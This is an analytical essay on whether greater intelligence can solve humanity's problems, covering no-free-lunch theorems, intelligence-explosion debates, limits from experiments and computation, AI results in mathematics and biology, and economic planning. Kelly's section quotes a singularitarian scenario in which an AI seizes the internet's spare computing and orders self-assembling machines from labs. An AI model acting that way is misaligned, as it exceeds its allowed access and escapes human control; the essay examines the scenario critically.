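Some critics think general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Suppose a program has studied some examples and must answer yes or no for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the program has seen, any method of guessing will get one and a half right on average. In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert proved a general version, one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. He showed that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learning method gets half of the unseen cases right.

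The weak point of the no-free-lunch argument is its assumption that all sets of answers are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, past cases are no evidence about new ones. If it were true, people could not learn anything either. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add that nearly all the possible problems it covers are patternless. At most about one string of bits in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, while real data usually compress well. To test how widely different kinds of real data share patterns, they trained image-recognition networks on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks learned these too, and the researchers proved that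 much of their success would carry over to new cases.

A more modest result still holds. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some learnable task at which another learner succeeds, so no single method is best at everything. Believers in the strong version must therefore hope that the tasks a machine fails at are not ones people need done. But people also fail at some learnable tasks, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that outdoes them at everything they care about.

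### Intelligence, knowledge and power

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, would be a bad driver at first. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge of roads, while Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal. AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison would first give it the knowledge that the car's designers and training data supplied. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to turn experience into knowledge, and a very intelligent agent may still know less than an ordinary one with more experience.

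Intelligence is also different from the power to act. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, and it can still fail.

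They also describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In the opposite environment, which never gives any reward, AIXI would do no better than an agent that acted at random. Similarly, a prisoner may know where the key hangs and be unable to reach it. An agent can have a high average over all environments and still fail completely in a particular one. Premise 4 therefore needs separate evidence about the world people live in, even though defining intelligence as "the ability to achieve goals" can make it sound true by definition.

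### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where ability comes from

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about what intelligence consists of.

Hanson thinks ability is mostly a large stock of facts, skills, methods and tools that many people have built up piece by piece. Nobody expects to discover one principle of good cities that would let a village outgrow London in a week, and he sees no more reason to expect one for minds. He therefore expects AI to improve about as fast as people and machines can add to the stock, with many projects borrowing from one another.

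Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights into how minds work can take an AI project very far, because a good enough learner can acquire knowledge for itself. His favourite evidence is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet people have landed on the moon. Hanson replies that people pulled ahead because they became able to share what they learned, so each generation could add to what earlier ones had learned.

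In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days and surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view. Hanson answered that success at one narrow game is weak evidence about broad ability.

Later evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Goldblum and colleagues describe how a few general designs replaced the separate systems engineers had built for images, speech and text, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. And *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes the steady fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance largely to many small improvements rather than a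 few breakthroughs.

Premise 3 could be true on either view. But if Hanson is right, raising intelligence means adding to a civilization's whole stock of knowledge and tools. The middle version of the claim then becomes harder to state, because it recommends investing in intelligence instead of other things, many of which Hanson considers part of what makes a mind capable.

### Computing power and runaway improvement

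Kurzweil's case for premise 3 depends heavily on the growth of computing power. The philosopher John Searle attacked that case in 1999, in a review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He imagines a man who doesn't know chess, in a room with a rule book. The man receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks up what to do and passes other symbols out. If the book is good enough, he will win chess games without understanding chess, and Searle says that Deep Blue understands no more than the man does. Searle adds that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated stomach could digest a pizza. Kurzweil answers in *The Singularity Is Near* that by the same argument the brain understands nothing, since no single neuron does.

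Searle's objection hardly affects premise 3, whoever is right. He grants, for the sake of argument, every gain in computing power that Kurzweil predicts, and says that he is writing about consciousness. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by what it does. A patient who needs a new drug can judge the agent that develops it the same way, but anyone hoping to live on as software would need an answer to Searle's objection.

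More computing power doesn't guarantee better results. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If a simulated world and everyone in it speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from limited information.

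The AI researcher Walsh (2016) makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. This is the first of his six arguments against a singularity, by which he means machines improving themselves so that their intelligence grows exponentially. He accepts much of premise 3, and expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, though perhaps only through painful human work. Yampolskiy (2017) answers all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He replies that nobody has spent thousands of years trying to train a dog, and that an old processor too slow to follow live speech could do so if it ran faster, though the processor example works only because someone has already written the speech program.

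Walsh next argues that human intelligence is not special, so there is no reason for runaway improvement to begin there. Yampolskiy replies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that any computer can. But one could say nearly the same of an insect, so the reply doesn't show that human intelligence is special. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen imagines an ant that might come to understand human civilization, given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks.

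Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's best argument is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. Walsh observed in 2016 that better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, the technique behind it. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Walsh's observation is now out of date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI systems found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. How much each round of improvement adds to the next is still uncertain.

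Diminishing returns could stop the process. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, intelligence will never get beyond double its starting level. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also shrink but whose total grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes about 272 million terms to pass 20. Ord shows that the time each round takes also matters. Intelligence can become infinite by a definite date only if the gains add up to infinity while the times add up to something finite. He thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds can become arbitrarily short, since making chips and training models take time. On his account, growth could still be exponential until it neared a separate ceiling, such as the limits of the available hardware or of intelligence itself. That ceiling could be very high, and a high ceiling would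 be enough for premise 3.

Nobody knows where people stand between the lowest and highest possible levels of intelligence. Hutter doubts that they are near the top but says he cannot rule it out. There is also no agreed scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly by the usual ratings, but exponentially by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Genewein and colleagues avoid the need for a scale by comparing results. To count as superintelligence in their sense, a system would have to outdo, on virtually every task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010.

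By late 2026 AI had not met that standard in every area, but it had done work that would have been remarkable for any human expert. Genewein and colleagues give examples including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids, with an added outside force, can break down in finite time, and a machine-checked proof of a leading conjecture about quantum computers. AI also translated about 500,000 lines of the Bun software into another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are still weak at continuous learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

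### Problems that grow faster than computing power

Walsh's last argument concerns problems that become much harder as they get bigger. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, since every known exact method can take impossibly long if the list is long enough. Computer scientists call a problem P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly. Most believe that some NP problems are not in P. Other questions are undecidable, which means no program can answer every case. Yampolskiy agrees but says a superintelligence need not solve such problems, since there are plenty of others.

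The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in posts that Branwen quotes. Naam pointed out that chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still found molecules hard to model, and that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. Designing a mind might be similarly hard. If the effort grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

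The 70 per cent figure comes from comparing √2 with 2, which does not fit Naam's own starting point, where a team of intelligence 1 has already built an AI of intelligence 2. Under the same square law, that AI could build a successor of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. The next would reach about 3.4, and the series would approach 4. In a second post, Naam started from a designer that can build something twice as intelligent as itself, and found that growth levels off under almost any such law. This counts against a runaway process, but a machine four times as intelligent as a whole research team would still largely satisfy premise 3. Naam also says his models leave out the general improvement of hardware over time, though they count any hardware the machine designs for itself.

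Protein folding turned out to be an unlucky example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned from the many protein structures that experimenters had already measured, and didn't simulate the physics or solve the general problem. Natural proteins are probably easier than the worst cases, since evolution has favoured ones that fold reliably.

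Branwen points out that theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people are often content with a good answer in an ordinary case. By 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the problem. Warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't need good vision, and spies steal a password instead of breaking the code. Some of the supposed barriers are also unproved. In 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how slow any method for a standard NP problem must be.

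The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a machine with one overriding goal could not be flexibly intelligent, because intelligence needs many built-in values to pick out what is relevant. His argument rests on the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. Assuming about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, he calculates that there are 30⁶⁰ possible chess games, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life has no fixed list of moves, so a machine whose only goal is making paperclips could never list everything that might get in its way, from hurricanes to nesting birds.

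The number is right, but chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997 without examining all those games. Deep Blue checked 200 million positions a second, and at that rate it would have needed nearly 10⁷³ years to get through them all. Instead, it usually looked about twelve moves ahead, counting both sides, and scored the resulting positions using some 8,000 factors. Heylighen agrees that such rules of thumb avoid the explosion, and says that language models also avoid it by going straight to plausible next steps. He objects that rules of thumb tend to work only in one field. Yet Deep Blue's scoring rules served its single goal of winning, which shows that a system with a fixed goal can have a good sense of what is relevant, at least in a closed game. Counting sequences cannot settle the harder question of whether this holds in the open world.

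### What an ideal reasoner could not do

Some limits would apply no matter how good the shortcuts became. Genewein and colleagues group these limits under six headings, and write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

| Limit | What a superintelligence could not do |
|---|---|
| Physics | Send signals faster than light, or store unlimited information in a finite space |
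| Real time | Learn the result of a process at once, if no simulation of it is accurate enough |
| Handling matter | Build every arrangement it can describe, or build anything without time and energy |
| Ignorance | Measure the world exactly, or predict and control all of it |
| Complexity | Solve every large case of the hardest problems exactly in a usable time |
| Logic | Decide for every program whether it will ever stop |

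These limits refute premise 4 if "whatever else a solution needs" allows no exceptions. They are much less useful for judging particular hopes. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of earlier centuries.

Ord adds limits that are closer to everyday problems. Even the best possible reasoner would have to run experiments, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. It could also lose an unbalanced game, just as a perfect chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a good one. Thinking harder would not help that player, who already finds the best move in every position. To win, the player would need the queen back or a weaker opponent.

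## What thinking can settle without experiment

Premise 4, that enough intelligence can obtain whatever else a solution needs, is easiest to test in science. Scientists need evidence as well as ideas, and evidence can take a long time to gather. However clever a researcher is, she has to wait five years to learn whether a vaccine still protects people after five years, unless she can find an earlier sign of protection. How much intelligence can speed up science therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much better thinking can shorten the rest.

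### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kevin Kelly made the best-known objection of this kind in *Thinkism*, published in The Technium on his website in late 2008. He concedes that nothing in the universe or in human minds would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, and he thinks it may well arrive before 2045. He then supposes that people recognise such a machine on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

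He contrasts this with a scenario he quotes from singularitarians, in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns in a few more hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins for customers. Two days later the parcels arrive, and their contents assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

Kelly says that this confuses intelligence with work. He quotes a remark from a Singularity Institute essay that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He calls the assumption behind this remark "thinkism."

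He rejects it for two reasons. First, the existing records don't contain the answers. Nobody could work out how the human body ages by reading all the scientific literature, because scientists haven't yet done many of the necessary experiments. As he puts it, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Second, experiments take time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it imitates, but scientists have to check it against the real process, which runs at its normal speed.

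Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but no one could be sure they were right until 2012, when physicists found it with a collider 27 kilometres around.

Kelly's conclusion goes further than his argument. He tells readers not to worry about a singularity in their lifetimes, yet he also hopes that superhuman AI will speed up discovery significantly, and he doesn't estimate by how much. If science went ten times faster, the world wouldn't change overnight, but people would still see a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. His argument works well against a transformation within days, but it does not refute the strong version of the claim, which sets no date.

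### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, answered Kelly at length in *Think Twice* (2013). He thinks the dispute depends on how much a mind can conclude from the data it already has, and on whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

To show that people draw conclusions slowly, Anissimov lists inventions that seem to have come late. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The Assyrians had a lens 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 100 BC, used some 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the sun, moon and planets, and nobody built comparable machinery for more than 1,400 years. An eighth-century Indian text mentioned inoculation against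 smallpox, but vaccination began only in 1796. Anissimov counts this delay as 2,550 years, which assumes that the text dates from 750 BC. If it dates from the eighth century AD, the delay was about a thousand years.

The balloon is Anissimov's best case, because it was easy to test. Anyone with cloth, a fire and the idea could have tried it in an afternoon. His other cases are less clear, since lens makers needed good glass and long practice in grinding it, and he acknowledges that Greek civilization may have been too small to sustain the production of complex gears.

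Hindsight also makes the missing ideas look more obvious than they were. An inventor in ancient Rome could not have known that hot air would lift him and strapped-on wings would not, so he would have had to try both. The late inventions are good evidence that people overlook workable ideas for centuries, but not that a better thinker could have done without the tests.

Amodei gives a better-documented example in CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. He says scientists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. But for part of that time, biologists didn't know what CRISPR did. They first noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and an experiment didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them to resist viruses. The gene-editing tool followed five years later.

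Anissimov also argues that research as a whole can go much faster even if natural processes don't. He credits the six years of the Second World War with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation was three to four times faster than before. The list is generous, since radar was in use before the war and the first jet aircraft flew in August 1939. He attributes the speedup to more money, more trained scientists, harder work and the company of other brilliant people. An AI that could copy itself would easily supply the scientists and the hard work, but it would still have to raise the money and build the laboratories.

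### How much a little data can show

Anissimov cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of data. He suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less data than people suppose.

However, the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. Thirty-seven bits are enough to pick out one person from a list of 100 billion, so 168 bits are easily enough to identify a face the viewer has seen before, though too few to convey a stranger's face in much detail. A scientist studying an unknown disease has no such list to choose from.

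Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about small amounts of data in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and astronomers record the changes as ones and zeros. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a 512-by-256 grid of 32-bit cells. Another grid follows ten years later, and then more. People work out that the grids are pictures of objects in five-dimensional space. Eventually they infer much of that world's physics and the psychology of the aliens who live there, and they take control of that world before the aliens notice.

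He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that n bits of data can at best single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, because each bit can, on average, eliminate no more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits are enough for a million possibilities. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds more than 7 million bits, so this limit would easily allow one frame to distinguish among theories that a page of equations can express.

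A computational physicist replied to that one passage in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist objects that successive frames mostly repeat one another and that hardly any of their bits bear on gravity. Newton's law says that two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the gravitational force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre towards the other. The post gives about a tenth of that distance because its author didn't divide the force by the apple's mass. No webcam could detect either distance, and a light breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this gravitational force does.

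Many theories would explain why the apples fall. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to use heavy lead balls and a delicate balance inside a case that kept out the wind. The physicist also admits that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are a trick. They are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

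Some commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that the equations of general relativity are short in the right notation, so a mind that ranks theories by simplicity might think of them early. Yudkowsky had also said only that the theory would be one hypothesis among others, and perhaps not the leading one. On that reading, he and the physicist could both be right. A powerful mind might think of general relativity after three frames but have no way to tell whether it was true, which an engineer would need to know before using it to correct the clocks on a satellite.

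Much of the progress in Yudkowsky's story also comes from new data. People have ten years to think about the first grid and still can't decide between two theories of what it shows. The second grid eliminates one of them, and the third forces a major change in the other. Near the end, people read the aliens' physics papers, learn from the aliens' experiments, and persuade somebody in that world to mix the contents of some vials.

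### What computers can simulate

If a computer could simulate cells and patients accurately, scientists could do many of their experiments in simulation, and Kelly's distinction between thinking and experimenting would matter much less. A reader made a similar objection when Kelly reissued his essay in a newsletter, arguing that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with detailed digital copies of what they study, and that experimenting on such a model is thinking.

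Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs of digital money, argued against relying on this in a 2011 blog post about the singularity. He had worked with genetic programming, in which a computer generates many candidate designs, tests them, and combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation. The tests require a simulation that predicts, for example, how each electronic circuit would behave, so the method can reveal only as much about the world as the simulation gets right.

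Szabo thought simulations left out too much of the world for most purposes. He wrote that after about twenty years of genetic programming, its pioneer John Koza had produced roughly twenty useful inventions, mostly in areas of electronics that are easy to simulate. Szabo predicted much faster progress in whatever computers could simulate well, slower progress elsewhere, and no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

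He underestimated the approach AlphaFold later used to get around the problem. A machine learning system doesn't need a simulation if enough people have already done the experiments. This approach helps less with a question nobody has investigated yet.

Anissimov agrees that real experiments will be needed to confirm each model, but argues that a fast mind could then reuse the confirmed parts very quickly, as engineers now design bridges from known laws. This works well when a new problem resembles the tested ones. Drug developers often find that the new problem is different, since a compound that cures mice can fail in people.

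### How waiting limits the speed of research

Suppose that a project takes ten years and that 60 per cent of the time goes on waiting for experiments. If thinking became instant, six years of waiting would remain, and the project would go 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast. More generally, if waiting takes a share w of the project and thinking becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

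As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/w. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Most of the gain comes early. In this example, thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.56 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times faster makes it just under 1.67 times as fast.

Anissimov replies to Kelly, in effect, that intelligence can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. He lists four ways: running each experiment faster, getting more from each one, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. One screening machine he describes tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover, though he has no evidence for that ratio.

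The table shows what these changes could do if the six years of waiting consist of twelve six-month experiments, run one after another. Thinking is instant in every row.

| Change to the experiments | Waiting left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Half of them prove unnecessary | 3 years | 3.3 |
| All twelve, in three rounds of four | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
| Three rounds of four, each lasting three months | 9 months | 13.3 |

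So the limit can rise from 1.67 to 13 even if no experiment gives instant results. With enough laboratories, the total number of experiments no longer matters. The time they take is the length of the longest chain in which each experiment depends on the result of the one before, multiplied by the time per experiment. The third row requires four laboratories at once instead of one, and laboratories are what economists call a complement to intelligence.

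Once a project has to wait for the result of an experiment, faster thinking no longer speeds it up. Anissimov imagines minds that run ten million times faster than human ones. A cell culture that takes a week would seem to such a mind to last about 190,000 years. The mind would have plenty of time to plan the next experiment, but it would still have to wait for the culture to grow.

### Amodei's five limits

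Amodei asks the same question about whole fields of research. He borrows from economists, who study how much output rises when a firm adds more of one input and leaves the others unchanged. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from a little more intelligence when nothing else changes. He names five things that might limit a very intelligent machine, and thinks some of them will limit it less over time.

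| Limit | Example | How intelligence might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Find ways to learn in a dish what now requires a live animal |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too few collider results to choose between them | Help to build a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems | Very little, in the general case |
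| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

The first three limits apply directly to biology, and the fourth applies once a treatment reaches patients. Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His reason is that more than half of the field's progress arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few researchers often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and they often began as cheap side projects. Most don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once.

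This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Researchers who make one great discovery get better laboratories and better students, which help them make the next. Anyone who studies only successful side projects will also miss the many that failed, some of which may have been just as clever.

Amodei's forecast requires biology to go about ten times as fast. The ten-year project above would have to finish in one year, which leaves time for at most two rounds of six-month experiments even if thinking is instant. A field can also speed up by running ten times as many ten-year projects, but the extra results would start to arrive only after ten years. The period his forecast covers would already be over by then, so he needs shorter projects as well as more of them.

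He is very sceptical that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one. At that rate, the ten-year project would have to be finished in about five weeks, and many animal experiments take months. He thinks some things cannot be deduced and scientists have to learn them by trial and error.

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. A statistical rule of thumb supports him. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 16(σ/Δ)² patients in each group, where Δ is the average benefit and σ measures how much results vary between patients. Each group therefore needs about 1,600 patients if the average benefit is a tenth of σ, but only about 16 if it is as large as σ.

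A better drug thus needs fewer people in its trial, but the trial may not be any shorter, because patients still have to take the drug for years before doctors can know its long-term effects. Amodei recognises that this is a particular problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes for reliable early signs that ageing has slowed.

The COVID vaccines, which Amodei cites as a fast case, also show how little of the development time can go to thinking. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised it in December. Instant design would have saved two days in eleven months, although the design was quick only because scientists had spent decades on the underlying methods. Amodei thinks that regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, but this would have required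 changes to rules and institutions that the vaccine's inventors could not have made by understanding biology better.

Some readers on LessWrong think Amodei concedes too much to these limits. One points out that his forecast seems to assume machines only a little smarter than the best people for the whole five to ten years, when they might become far smarter and far more numerous. Another expects humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots could work all night and save the time technicians spend handling samples, but the cells would grow no faster. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still constrain what smarter machines can do.

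According to Amodei, many biologists object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. He answers that they are picturing a tool for analysis, while he has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out. This answers the objection, provided there are enough robots, people and laboratories to run the experiments.

### Mathematics and biology in 2026

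Mathematicians need no laboratory to prove a theorem, so their subject is the best place to see what thinking can achieve alone. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers, those that only 1 and themselves divide. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of x the estimate is wrong by less than

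√x · ln x / (8π)

The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about 1.1 million. Computers have tested the hypothesis in trillions of cases without finding an exception, but no number of tests could prove it, because there are infinitely many cases.

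On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as code instead of an ordinary paper, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Lean users certified the proof as correct a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

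The proof took months of work, and Claude did not find it alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work. He began in an easier area of mathematics, then moved to one where he thought he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument. Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it did. Alpöge says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

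OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and in October 2026 it published solutions or progress on 372 of them. (The count in Torres is 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.) This is a very large number for one release, but the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine problems in ten, although none of them needed an experiment. Discovery is therefore limited by the difficulty of reasoning as well as by the wait for evidence. Greater intelligence should help most with problems that are hard to reason about.

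These results fit Szabo's prediction that progress would be fastest where a computer can test its own attempts. Lean can reject a faulty proof without a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial. Biologists had no such program to check the discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. In early October, according to CNN's report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, nobody yet knew what the system did, and a researcher said that a Copenhagen team had already made essentially the same finding. The search was possible only because biologists had spent decades collecting and sequencing DNA.

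A drug trial takes much longer than a database search. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for a disease that scars the lungs. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 less. The groups were small, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

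By the company's account, it went from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, which is much quicker than usual. The project took roughly six years from the start of that work to the published trial. If the design work had taken no time, the company would have reached the same point about 1.3 times as fast.

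## Economic problems: planning, scarcity and output

Economists have argued for a century about whether running an economy is an information problem. The argument began when some socialists proposed that a central office decide what every factory should make, and their opponents replied that no office could know enough to do this well. If central planning fails only because officials know too little and calculate too slowly, a superintelligence might succeed where Soviet planners failed.

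### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would make transport cheaper, but it would use iron, coal and labour that other projects also need. A private company would add up the costs in money and compare the total with the expected gain. A government without prices could count the tonnes of iron and hours of work, but it would have no way to add them together. Mises argued that prices for such things arise only when their owners trade them, so a state that owned every mine and machine would have no meaningful prices to calculate with.

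The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel and order the managers of state factories to treat it as a real one. The managers would produce steel as cheaply as they could, and expand output until one more tonne cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Lange thought markets found their prices in much the same way. Towards the end of his life he wrote that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second.

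Hayek agreed that the problem was one of knowledge. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he wrote that if somebody knew everyone's preferences and the available means of production, finding the best use for those means would be a matter of pure logic. But he denied that any single mind could gather this knowledge. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and official statistics leave such details out. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

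So Hayek accepted something close to premise 1 when it came to allocating resources, but disputed whether one mind could get the information. Even his all-knowing planner would not abolish scarcity. She could stop factories from making boots that nobody wants. But if the country had enough cement for a hospital or a school but not both, she would still have to leave one unbuilt.

### How much computing a plan would take

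Working through Hayek's "pure logic" also takes time. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Shalizi (2012), estimates how much. It starts from linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised in 1939 to get the most out of limited machines and materials. The planner chooses something to maximise, such as a weighted total of all goods, and lists the limits on inputs such as cotton and machine time. A computer then looks for the best plan within those limits. The method assumes that making twice as many towels always takes exactly twice the inputs.

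Suppose there are n quantities to choose and m limits. The best general guarantee that Shalizi knew of made the number of arithmetic steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. The logarithm means that settling for a rougher plan saves little time. If m is much smaller than n, the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, so a thousand times as many goods take about 30 billion times as many steps.

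The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing separately. For 12 million goods, n^3.5 is about 6 × 10²⁴ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, which the fastest machines now exceed, would need about 70 days, which is tolerable for an annual plan. However, a coat in Moscow doesn't help anyone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, n is 12 billion and the calculation would take about 6 billion years.

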